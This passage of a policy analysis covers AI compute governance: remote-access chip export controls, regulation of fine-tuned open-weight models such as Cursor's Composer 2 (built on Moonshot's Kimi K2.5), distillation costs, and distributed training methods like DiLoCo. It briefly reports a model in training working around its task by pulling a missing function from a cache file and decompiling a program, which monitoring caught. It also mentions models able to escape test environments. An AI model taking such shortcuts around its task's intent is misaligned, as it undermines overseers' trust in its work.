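Supporters of cloud controls point out that a rented chip trains a model as well as a purchased one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the hardware. If Washington has good reasons to keep 36,000 B200s out of Shanghai, it makes little sense to let a Shanghai company use them in Malaysia and send the results home.

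Opponents worry that controls on remote access will harm American companies. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act would probably hinder foreign militaries, but argues that it would also limit innovation in the United States. Checks on customers cost money, and buyers who dislike them may look for suppliers with fewer checks. The November rule creates this risk mainly for Nvidia and AMD, whose customers now have to explain their business to a foreign government.

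Another objection is strategic. When a Chinese company rents chips in a third country, the operator can switch them off and the host government can send in inspectors, but neither can do this in China. If the rule persuades ByteDance to fill data centers at home with Chinese chips, the United States loses a form of control that it might want later. This objection is weaker while China cannot make enough good chips, because cutting off rentals then slows Chinese developers. Once it can, the rule mostly moves their work to data centers that outsiders cannot inspect.

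American policy is not consistent on this point. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, and under the January policy a Chinese company can get a license to buy H200s and install them in China. The same company cannot rent 758 of them in Malaysia unless the operator gets a license. The rules do not contradict each other, because both the sale and the rental need a license. But a government that cared most about being able to stop a training run would restrict rentals less than sales.

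### The rule as a tool for pacing

BIS wrote the rule to hold back China, not to pace AI development in general, and the rule places no limit on what OpenAI or Anthropic may train, in the United States or abroad. It could still make a slowdown easier for Washington to accept. Amodei wants to combine limits on Chinese access to foreign data centers with domestic rules, and the BIS rule provides only the first. Beijing probably sees it as an attempt to win the AI race.

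The rule's effect on Chinese developers is also limited. If rentals abroad supply about a fifth of China's compute, as ChinaTalk estimates, even perfect enforcement would leave the other four-fifths untouched. Some rentals will continue under licenses or below the threshold.

Others could move to the United States, since chips that never leave the country fall outside the rule's text, as National Law Review confirms. The Remote Access Security Act would deal with this, and the 2024 proposal would at least have required identifying the customer. Without either, a Chinese company may face fewer restrictions under this rule when it rents chips in Virginia than in Johor, Malaysia. American cloud companies might still refuse such a customer for other reasons, and the US government could learn about the customer more easily.

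The rule applies only to chips that American export law covers. These include foreign-made chips based on American technology, and they stay covered when installed in foreign servers. The rule also restricts one alternative by making it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. But it gives Washington no practical way to stop a Malaysian operator from installing chips made in a Chinese factory.

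For pacing, the customer checks are probably more useful than the licenses, since neither Malaysia nor the United States knew much about the tenants before. An operator that wants more Nvidia chips now has to find out who owns its customers, and if any are Chinese, it has to add up the capacity they use. A pacing agreement would need the same information about every large tenant, including American ones.

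The records still have serious gaps. The operator sends them to the supplier, which gives them to BIS on request, but the host government doesn't see them unless it passes its own law. Apart from the recommender exemption, the records also contain little about what a tenant does with the chips.

License conditions could fill part of that gap. Because BIS decides case by case, it could allow a Chinese tenant to serve users but not to pretrain, or require the operator to report any run above a certain size. The rule does not commit BIS to such conditions, and BIS would need some way to check that they were met. It could not impose them on an American tenant through section 744.24, which covers only companies from the listed countries and those that work for them.

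## Models fine-tuned in other countries, and how laws count them

The November rule restricts the chips a Chinese company can use to train a model. It has no effect once the company publishes the weights, because anyone abroad can then download them and continue the training. In 2026 an American company did this with a Chinese model, and the result came close to the best American models at programming.

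### Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming software that has since become Grok Build, released the coding model Composer 2. Cursor did not mention in its launch announcement that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. It confirmed the connection after users found references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot also confirmed it, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and added that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership.

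Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of further training. The first was continued pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code. The second was reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in a close copy of the software that Cursor's customers use.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model. Cursor used the rest across both stages. It built the successor, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi weights and raised its own share of the compute to 85 percent, according to Cursor's *Composer*. If Moonshot's training counts as one unit of compute, Cursor added about 3 units for Composer 2 and 5.7 for Composer 2.5.

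The table gives Cursor's figures for the three models, in percent.

| | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's share of the compute | 0 | about 75 | 85 |
| CursorBench-3 | 36.0 | 61.3 | – |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and which most resembles the tasks it trained Composer 2 for. There, Composer 2 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (58.2) and came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9). The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, may come mostly from the testing setup, since Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5 is 73.0, almost the same as Composer 2's score.

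An outside testing company, Artificial Analysis, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The ranking supports the claim that the finished product is strong, but it does not show how much of the ability came from Cursor's training and how much from Moonshot's.

### What further training adds

On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Composer 2 gained 14.4 points over Kimi for 3 units of compute, or 4.8 points per unit. Composer 2.5 gained another 7.6 points for a further 2.7 units, or about 2.9 per unit. The gain per unit fell, but developers usually expect similar gains from each doubling of compute rather than from each extra unit, and the gain per doubling rose. Going from 1 unit to 4 is two doublings, at 7.2 points each. Going from 4 to 6.7 is about three-quarters of a doubling, or roughly 10 points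 per doubling.

Better methods probably explain part of the second gain. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and a new technique that corrects the model at the exact step where it went wrong. The two models therefore cannot establish a fixed relationship between compute and ability. Both sets of scores also come from the company that sells the models.

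Much smaller amounts of further training can also have large effects. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 model into R1, which reasons at length before answering, had taken about 147,000 hours of chip time, or about 5 percent of the 2.8 million hours spent on V3, and had cost $294,000. R1 scored 80 percent on AIME, an American mathematics competition, up from V3's 39 percent. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show a similar jump between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in pretraining loss.

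The loss does reflect some later training. Cursor's researchers gave a smaller model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, three amounts of continued pretraining and then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards. A perplexity limit would therefore have captured Cursor's continued pretraining, but not most of what reinforcement learning added.

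Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. The answer affects who should test for danger. If the abilities already existed, the original developer could find them by letting the base model try each problem many times. When Cursor trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the average score and the best score over several attempts both rose. This suggests that the model learned to solve problems it had previously failed even with repeated tries. If so, Moonshot could not have found those abilities by testing Kimi K2.5 before its release.

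### Why nobody can take weights back

A downloaded set of weights is an ordinary file that works without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. Moonshot could end its partnership with Cursor, and Fireworks could stop hosting the model, but anyone who had saved the file could keep using it. A license may forbid some uses, and a court can enforce it against a company it can find, but enforcement does not delete copies in other countries.

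Fine-tuning also makes copies of a model harder to trace. A host can recognize an exact copy of a file from its digital fingerprint, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and therefore the fingerprint. In Cursor's case, users recognized the base model only because Cursor had left references to it in the product, which a more careful company could have removed.

### Distillation

Distillation transfers a model's abilities without copying its weights. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and records its answers. The developer then trains a second model, the student, to produce the same answers. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the intermediate steps as well. A developer who holds the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information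 than the answer alone.

This costs far less than training the teacher did. Suppose that a teacher trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes a trillion tokens of answers. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. For a student with 30 billion parameters:

generating the answers: 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

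training the student: 6 × (3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>12</sup> = 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

The total is 1.3 percent of what it took to train the teacher. The student will usually be weaker than the teacher, especially on subjects the questions did not cover.

A company that keeps its model's weights private has some chance of noticing when a customer uses the model's answers to train another model. At Composer 2.5's price of $2.50 per million output tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $2.5 million, a large purchase for one customer. The company can look for such patterns and close accounts, although a determined buyer can spread its questions over many of them. If the teacher model has open weights, the developer can generate the answers on its own chips, where nobody else sees them.

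A ban on distillation would be hard to write, since developers also use it on their own models. To correct a single step, for example, Cursor shows its model a hint, records how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint.

### Four rules for counting

Governments have taken different approaches to later training. The table shows where each rule stood in early December 2026.

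| Rule | How it treats later training | Status | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with 2025 guidelines | A modifier takes on duties above one-third of the original compute | In force; the guidelines are not binding | European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Adds later training to the original run; the line is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general |
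| US control on weights | Used a 10 percent test | Repealed | Nobody; formerly the Commerce Department |
| China's draft export controls | Sorts models by compute, size and ranking | Draft; registration already compulsory | Commerce ministry |

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model and adds heavier ones if the model carries "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, so the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines. Under these, the company becomes the provider of the modified version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

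Above that line, a modifier must document its own changes, summarize the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data. It does not have to redo the original developer's paperwork. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new version does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

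These rules apply to companies anywhere in the world that put a model on the EU market. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can demand information, test a model, order its recall and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that they are only its interpretation, though they will guide its enforcement.

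These enforcement powers date from August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some of the requests concerned safety and security. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

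Cursor used about three times the base model's compute, which is nine times the Commission's one-third threshold, so it counts as the provider of Composer 2 wherever it offers the model in the EU. Whether the model also carries systemic risk depends on its total compute, with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 30 trillion tokens, the usual rule of thumb gives 6 × (3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below that threshold. The Commission also counts the compute behind any weights a developer starts from, so Composer 2 comes to about 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enough to trigger the heavier duties.

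### Three firms or one

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and offers it in the EU. Three unrelated firms abroad then modify it, each using 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and passing its version to the next. A third of the original compute is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

| Modifier | FLOP added | Share of the compute behind its starting point | Becomes a provider? |
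|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 17% | No |
| Firm 2 | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 14% | No |
| Firm 3 | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 12.5% | No |
| One firm doing all the work | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 50% | Yes, with systemic risk |

The original developer has the full set of duties for the model it released, because the model's training compute, 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, is above the systemic-risk threshold. Those duties last as long as the model is on the market, but they cover only development the company does or commissions. None of the three firms has any duties as a provider. The final version has had 50% more training than the original, and no company has to assess the effects of the additional training.

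If one firm does all the work, it becomes the provider, even though the model that reaches users could be identical in both cases. It must notify the Commission, possibly before training ends, because the two-week deadline runs from when the firm knows it will cross the threshold. It must also assess the risks of its version and document its changes, which used 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

If the three firms do not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of 10<sup>25</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Each firm used 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so all three become providers. This gives modifiers a reason to find out the original figure, and a developer who keeps it secret can create duties for firms that modify the model. A firm can often make an estimate, because open-weight developers usually disclose the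 number of parameters and sometimes the number of training tokens. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, and an error of that size would not change any row of the table.

Who bears the duties also depends on the firms' contracts. If the three firms were working for the original developer, their training would count as part of the developer's own model, and the developer would bear the duties. If a fourth company had hired them to build a model that it then sold in the EU, that company would probably be the provider, though the Commission decides such cases individually.

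If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider, however little training it has done. The one-third rule therefore protects a modifier only when someone else is already responsible for the original model.

A related gap arises just below the systemic-risk line. Suppose training the original model took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total is now 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would normally bring the heavier duties. But the modifier added only 22 percent, too little to make it a provider, and the original developer did not do the training that took the model over the line. The Commission could still designate the model as carrying systemic risk on its own initiative, but it would first have to learn that the model exists.

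### California's total

Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting both the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can sue them for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

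The total of 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the European example is less than half of California's threshold, so none of the companies would have duties there. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 would also be exempt, at about 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the earlier estimate. Cursor's next model may not be exempt, because the company is training it from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute.

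With larger models, it becomes unclear whose compute counts. If the original took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and each of the three firms in turn adds 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the third firm's version has taken a total of 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> and is a frontier model under the statute. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model, and none of the four companies has. Read this way, the counting rule applies mainly to companies that keep improving their own models. A court could instead attribute the original run to whoever builds on it, since the words "a preceding foundation model" do not require that the same developer trained it. A small firm could then become a frontier developer by adding the last 1 percent.

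New York and Illinois have adopted laws with the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold as California, and Illinois also requires yearly independent audits of large developers. All three laws cover developers based elsewhere if their models are available to the state's users, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The threshold misses many strong models, including most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. California's technology department must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions, and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can check if a model is covered. That criterion would favor a rule based on published test results, because only the developer knows exactly how much compute it used.

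### Export controls on weights

The United States briefly controlled the export of model weights through the Diffusion Rule, now repealed. The rule required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it had a 10 percent test for later training. All three firms in the European example would have exceeded 10 percent, since they added 17, 14 and 12.5 percent, but their model would have been too small for the control to apply. The rule exempted published weights, so it would not have affected a model like Kimi K2.5 even if an American company had released it.

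On October 16, 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed requiring licenses to export the weights and core technology of leading models. The rules would cover any model that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no Chinese model released by late October had reached the compute threshold and that only four had passed the size threshold. The ranking test could cover many more models, because the draft does not name a ranking body.

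According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, some exports would be forbidden outright, including models with strong abilities to write and run malicious code, escape from test environments or copy themselves.

China's draft export controls would exempt technology that is already public. Kimi K2.5 is on servers around the world, so the draft would not affect Cursor or anyone else who trains it further. For future open-source models, the commerce ministry promises automatic licenses, which let a company go ahead with an export once it has registered it, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The controls would not cover access through websites and programming interfaces, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). A foreign company could therefore still distill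 a Chinese model by paying for its answers. Installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

Public comment closed on November 15, and the controls are still a draft. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing model weights, according to ChinaTalk.

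If so, the registration is more useful for pacing than the exemption suggests. Beijing could learn of a major open release before the weights were public, while a government could still stop it. Beijing would not intend to block releases as long as licenses are automatic, but the ministry could end automatic licensing for a particular class of models without building a new system. In the short term, the draft is unhelpful because it gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rule arrives.

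### How much to ask of modifiers

The Commission has practical reasons for keeping duties light. Most companies that fine-tune a model want it to follow a house style or answer questions about their own products. Making each of them a provider would produce thousands of risk assessments of nearly identical models. The original developer has already assessed the base model and usually knows far more about how the model works. The AI Office also has limited capacity. In its first month of enforcement, it was still trying to get basic summaries from more than 30 original developers.

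The Commission defends a relative threshold by pointing out that any given modification costs more on a larger model, so a fixed amount of compute would treat small and large models unequally. This is correct as far as it goes. With *P* parameters and *D* tokens, the usual rule of thumb turns the one-third test into:

6 × *P* × *D*<sub>modification</sub> > ⅓ × 6 × *P* × *D*<sub>original</sub>

The parameters cancel, which leaves *D*<sub>modification</sub> > ⅓ × *D*<sub>original</sub>. A modifier therefore becomes a provider if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Original developers keep using more tokens, so this threshold keeps rising, although a larger original data set doesn't make the same modification less risky. A modifier of a model trained on 30 trillion tokens can add almost 10 trillion without becoming a provider, while the limit for a model trained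 on 3 trillion is 1 trillion.

In absolute terms, the compute figures lead to odd results for the largest models. If a developer published a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, another company could add 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP without taking on any duties. A company that trained a model from scratch with 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take on all the duties, although its model would almost certainly be weaker than the modified one.

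The evidence on fine-tuning also weakens the case for the one-third threshold. DeepSeek's step from V3 to R1 took about 5 percent of the original compute and doubled the model's score in a hard mathematics competition. An outside firm that did the same work would have had no obligations under the threshold rule. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take much less compute still. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says it may change its approach.

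Further training can also introduce behavior that the original developer had no chance to test. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor had the model rebuild features that had been deleted from a program. In one case the model worked out a missing function from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the part it needed. Cursor caught both workarounds with monitoring tools. They were harmless, but they emerged during Cursor's training, so it makes sense for the company doing the training to be responsible for checking for such behavior.

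Lowering the threshold to 10 percent would cover more of these cases, but it would still miss R1 and would bring in some modifiers who make only trivial changes. It would be better to separate disclosure from the heavier duties. The rules could require any company selling a modified version of a systemic-risk model to name the base model and report the compute it added, which would take little work. Regulators could then add up the compute across a chain of modifications and ask for a full assessment when the total, or a score on a standard test, had risen by a set amount. Disclosure needs to be compulsory because companies may not volunteer it, as when Cursor did not mention Kimi at the launch.

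A company with no customers in the EU or the American states has no duties under any of these laws if it fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own research or for a government that wants it kept secret, so disclosure would not help. The company could also spread the work over several sites, as Cursor did with chips in three regions. Draft treaties that limit post-training would make such work unlawful in the countries that joined, but inspectors would still have to find it.

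## Training runs spread over several data centers

Cursor trained Composer 2 on chips in three regions. If a developer can split a frontier-sized pretraining run in the same way, a rule that applies to each data center separately could miss it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centers are a convenient place to apply AI rules because they are easy to detect and belong to a handful of companies. The paper describes two alternatives to a single site. A large company can link several of its own data centers, as companies already do, or volunteers can pool their chips over the internet. The largest models trained by volunteers have used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models.

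### Why the chips have to communicate

In ordinary training, many groups of chips hold identical copies of the model. At each step, every group processes a different part of a batch of text and computes a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to improve the predictions. The groups average their gradients and make the same update. No group can start the next step until the average is ready. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second.

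The run therefore goes only as fast as its slowest chip, and one broken chip can stop it. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 has a failure every three and a half minutes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which a cluster of that size spent only 72 percent of its time on useful work, or 88 percent if it could carry on with fewer chips after a failure.

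Distance makes this much worse. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, a single update of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter V3 model would take about eight days. The whole training run would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, lets each site work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced it at Google DeepMind. One round goes as follows:

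1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for *H* steps without contacting the others. It uses an ordinary optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights and sends only the difference.
4. The sites average these differences. With *k* sites, the average is Δ = [(θ − θ<sub>1</sub>) + … + (θ − θ<sub>k</sub>)] / *k*.
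5. A second, "outer" optimizer uses Δ to update the shared weights, and the next round begins from there.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and four sites finish the round with 0.46, 0.48, 0.44 and 0.46. The differences are 0.04, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.04, which average 0.04. Subtracting that from 0.50 gives 0.46, the average of the four new weights. The outer optimizer also adds some of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been falling for several rounds would end up below 0.46. In the 2023 experiments, adding this movement worked much better than plain averaging.

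Those experiments used eight sites and exchanged changes every 500 steps. A model with 150 million parameters reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and time. Longer gaps between exchanges lower quality slightly, because the copies drift apart as each adapts to its own data. With 1,000 steps between exchanges, perplexity was 2.9 percent higher than with 50.

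The largest of these models had only 400 million parameters, and the method appears to need more extra compute in later work. Epoch AI calculates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that a developer using eight sites instead of one needs about 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the compute needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as one. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the inefficiency to the step that combines the copies of the model, which researchers are still trying to improve.

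### Traffic for a 10-billion-parameter model

The weights of a model with 10 billion parameters take up 20 GB when stored as 16-bit numbers. A site that sends a change for every weight therefore sends 20 GB, or 160 gigabits, at each exchange. The table uses an assumed step time of 23 seconds, about the same as in the INTELLECT-1 run described below, and includes only the data that one site sends.

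| | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent in 100,000 steps | 2,000 TB | 4 TB |
| Average line speed needed | 7 gigabits a second | 14 megabits a second |
| Time spent training on a 1-gigabit line, if the chips wait for each exchange | 13% | 99% |

If chips connected by a 1-gigabit line exchanged data at every step, they would train for 23 seconds and then wait 160 seconds. DiLoCo would let them train for more than three hours before the same wait by exchanging data less often.

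Developers can reduce the traffic further. A site can send its weights a piece at a time while it continues training, which avoids sudden peaks. It can also round the numbers to fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later.

### Runs over the internet

Three public runs show the progress of pooled computing. The start-up Prime Intellect organized INTELLECT-1, which its *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) calls the first globally trained model with 10 billion parameters. Nous Research followed with Consilience. The largest model is from Covenant AI. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the other two and with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the usual way in 2023. The compute figures use the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

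| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| FLOP | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Largest number of participants at once | 14 | – | 20 | 1 |
| Share of time spent training | 82% | – | 94.5% | – |
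| Score on MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent. Consilience did no better than guessing, and INTELLECT-1 did not do much better. Covenant-72B matched LLaMA-2-70B, a model then three years old, with a little over half the compute, though Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that better training data may explain some of that. After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B solved fewer school mathematics problems than K2, a conventionally trained model of similar size (63.9 percent against 79.0).

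Covenant-72B's engineering is more impressive than its scores. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged their changes to the model in only 70 seconds, although it was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1. They sent the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits, while sending all 4,096 changes as 32-bit numbers would take 131,072, about 146 times as many.

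Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission. Software tested whether a participant's changes improved the model's predictions and accepted up to 20 contributions a round. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. Each needed at least eight B200 chips, which would cost about $350,000 at the price Indosat paid per chip in Indonesia, more than most hobbyists could afford.

Organizers can train a model on consumer hardware if they split it so that no participant has to hold all of it. In June 2026 the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on thousands of mixed chips, including gaming cards, according to Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026).

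### Google's version

In Google's newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, the sites no longer wait for one another. A central program collects changes from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back updated weights. If a site fails, the others continue, and the failed site catches up when it returns. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight such sites spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could drop broken chips.

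*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have allowed. Models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models.

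The method can also combine old and new chips and use spare ones. In one experiment, a run started with four groups of chips and added up to twelve more when they were available. It finished in 62 percent of the time without using more total compute.

These results make it likely that a frontier developer could train this way, but they don't prove it. The largest run for which Google published a detailed comparison with ordinary training used about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, thousands of times less than a frontier model uses. But Douillard, Rush and colleagues find that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

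### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

In pretraining, all the chips have to synchronize the model's weights regularly. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation goes into generating answers to problems, and the chips that do this don't need to communicate with one another. Each needs a recent copy of the model, which it uses to generate several answers to a problem. A program scores the answers, and the chip sends the text and scores to a smaller group of training chips, which update the weights.

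The copies can also be slightly out of date. Developers often let the chips generate answers with weights from two to five updates ago, so they can send new weights without pausing the work. The weights of a model with 32 billion parameters are 64 GB, while an answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text.

Prime Intellect trained a model of that size, *INTELLECT-2* (2025), by reinforcement learning on a network that anyone could join. More than 800 machines contributed, and generating answers took four times as much compute as training on them, according to Epoch AI. Companies can divide the work between their own data centers in the same way. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which 16 chips in one data center trained a model and 8 chips in another generated the answers. A full step took 60 seconds. Once one group of chips in the second data center had the new weights, the other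 groups could copy them locally in 0.45 seconds.

Central clusters still have advantages. Prime Intellect trained its next model, the larger INTELLECT-3, centrally. But a pacing rule that covered only large, tightly connected clusters would be least effective at limiting reinforcement learning, the stage that a perplexity limit also largely fails to cover.

### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest frontier models. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and that used in frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would close in five and a half years.

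The 20-fold annual growth in internet training runs did not continue in 2026. Another year of it would have produced a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for 2025, and the model Pluralis trained in June was much smaller. Grok 4's training run is still about 1,000 times as large as Covenant-72B's. If the largest frontier runs have grown fivefold since Grok 4, they are now about 5,000 times as large. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be about 200 times as large.

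The difference in speed may be larger than Epoch AI estimated. It put Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. But with Lidin and colleagues' settings, 20 participants processed about 236 million tokens every 21 minutes. For a model of this size, that is only about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, nearly 4,000 times slower than the data center.

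Epoch AI estimated how large these networks could become by looking at other pooled computing projects. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, could have done a run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin miners have built about $30 billion of infrastructure. Their machines cannot train AI models, but the same money would buy a data center capable of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold but is unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. Bandwidth is a smaller obstacle than getting enough people to contribute expensive chips.

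### Companies that link their own data centers

A company with its own data centers can avoid most of these problems by laying cable. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyzes a hypothetical training run that uses 10 gigawatts at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of optical fiber. Over 100 days it would perform 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, 100 times as many as it took to train Grok 4.

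The sites in this plan exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training, so they don't need DiLoCo and the model loses no quality. Each step takes about five seconds of computing, and the exchange adds less than a quarter of a second. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and the cable would have enough capacity for a model with 72 trillion parameters. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the $90 billion that the data centers would cost without chips.

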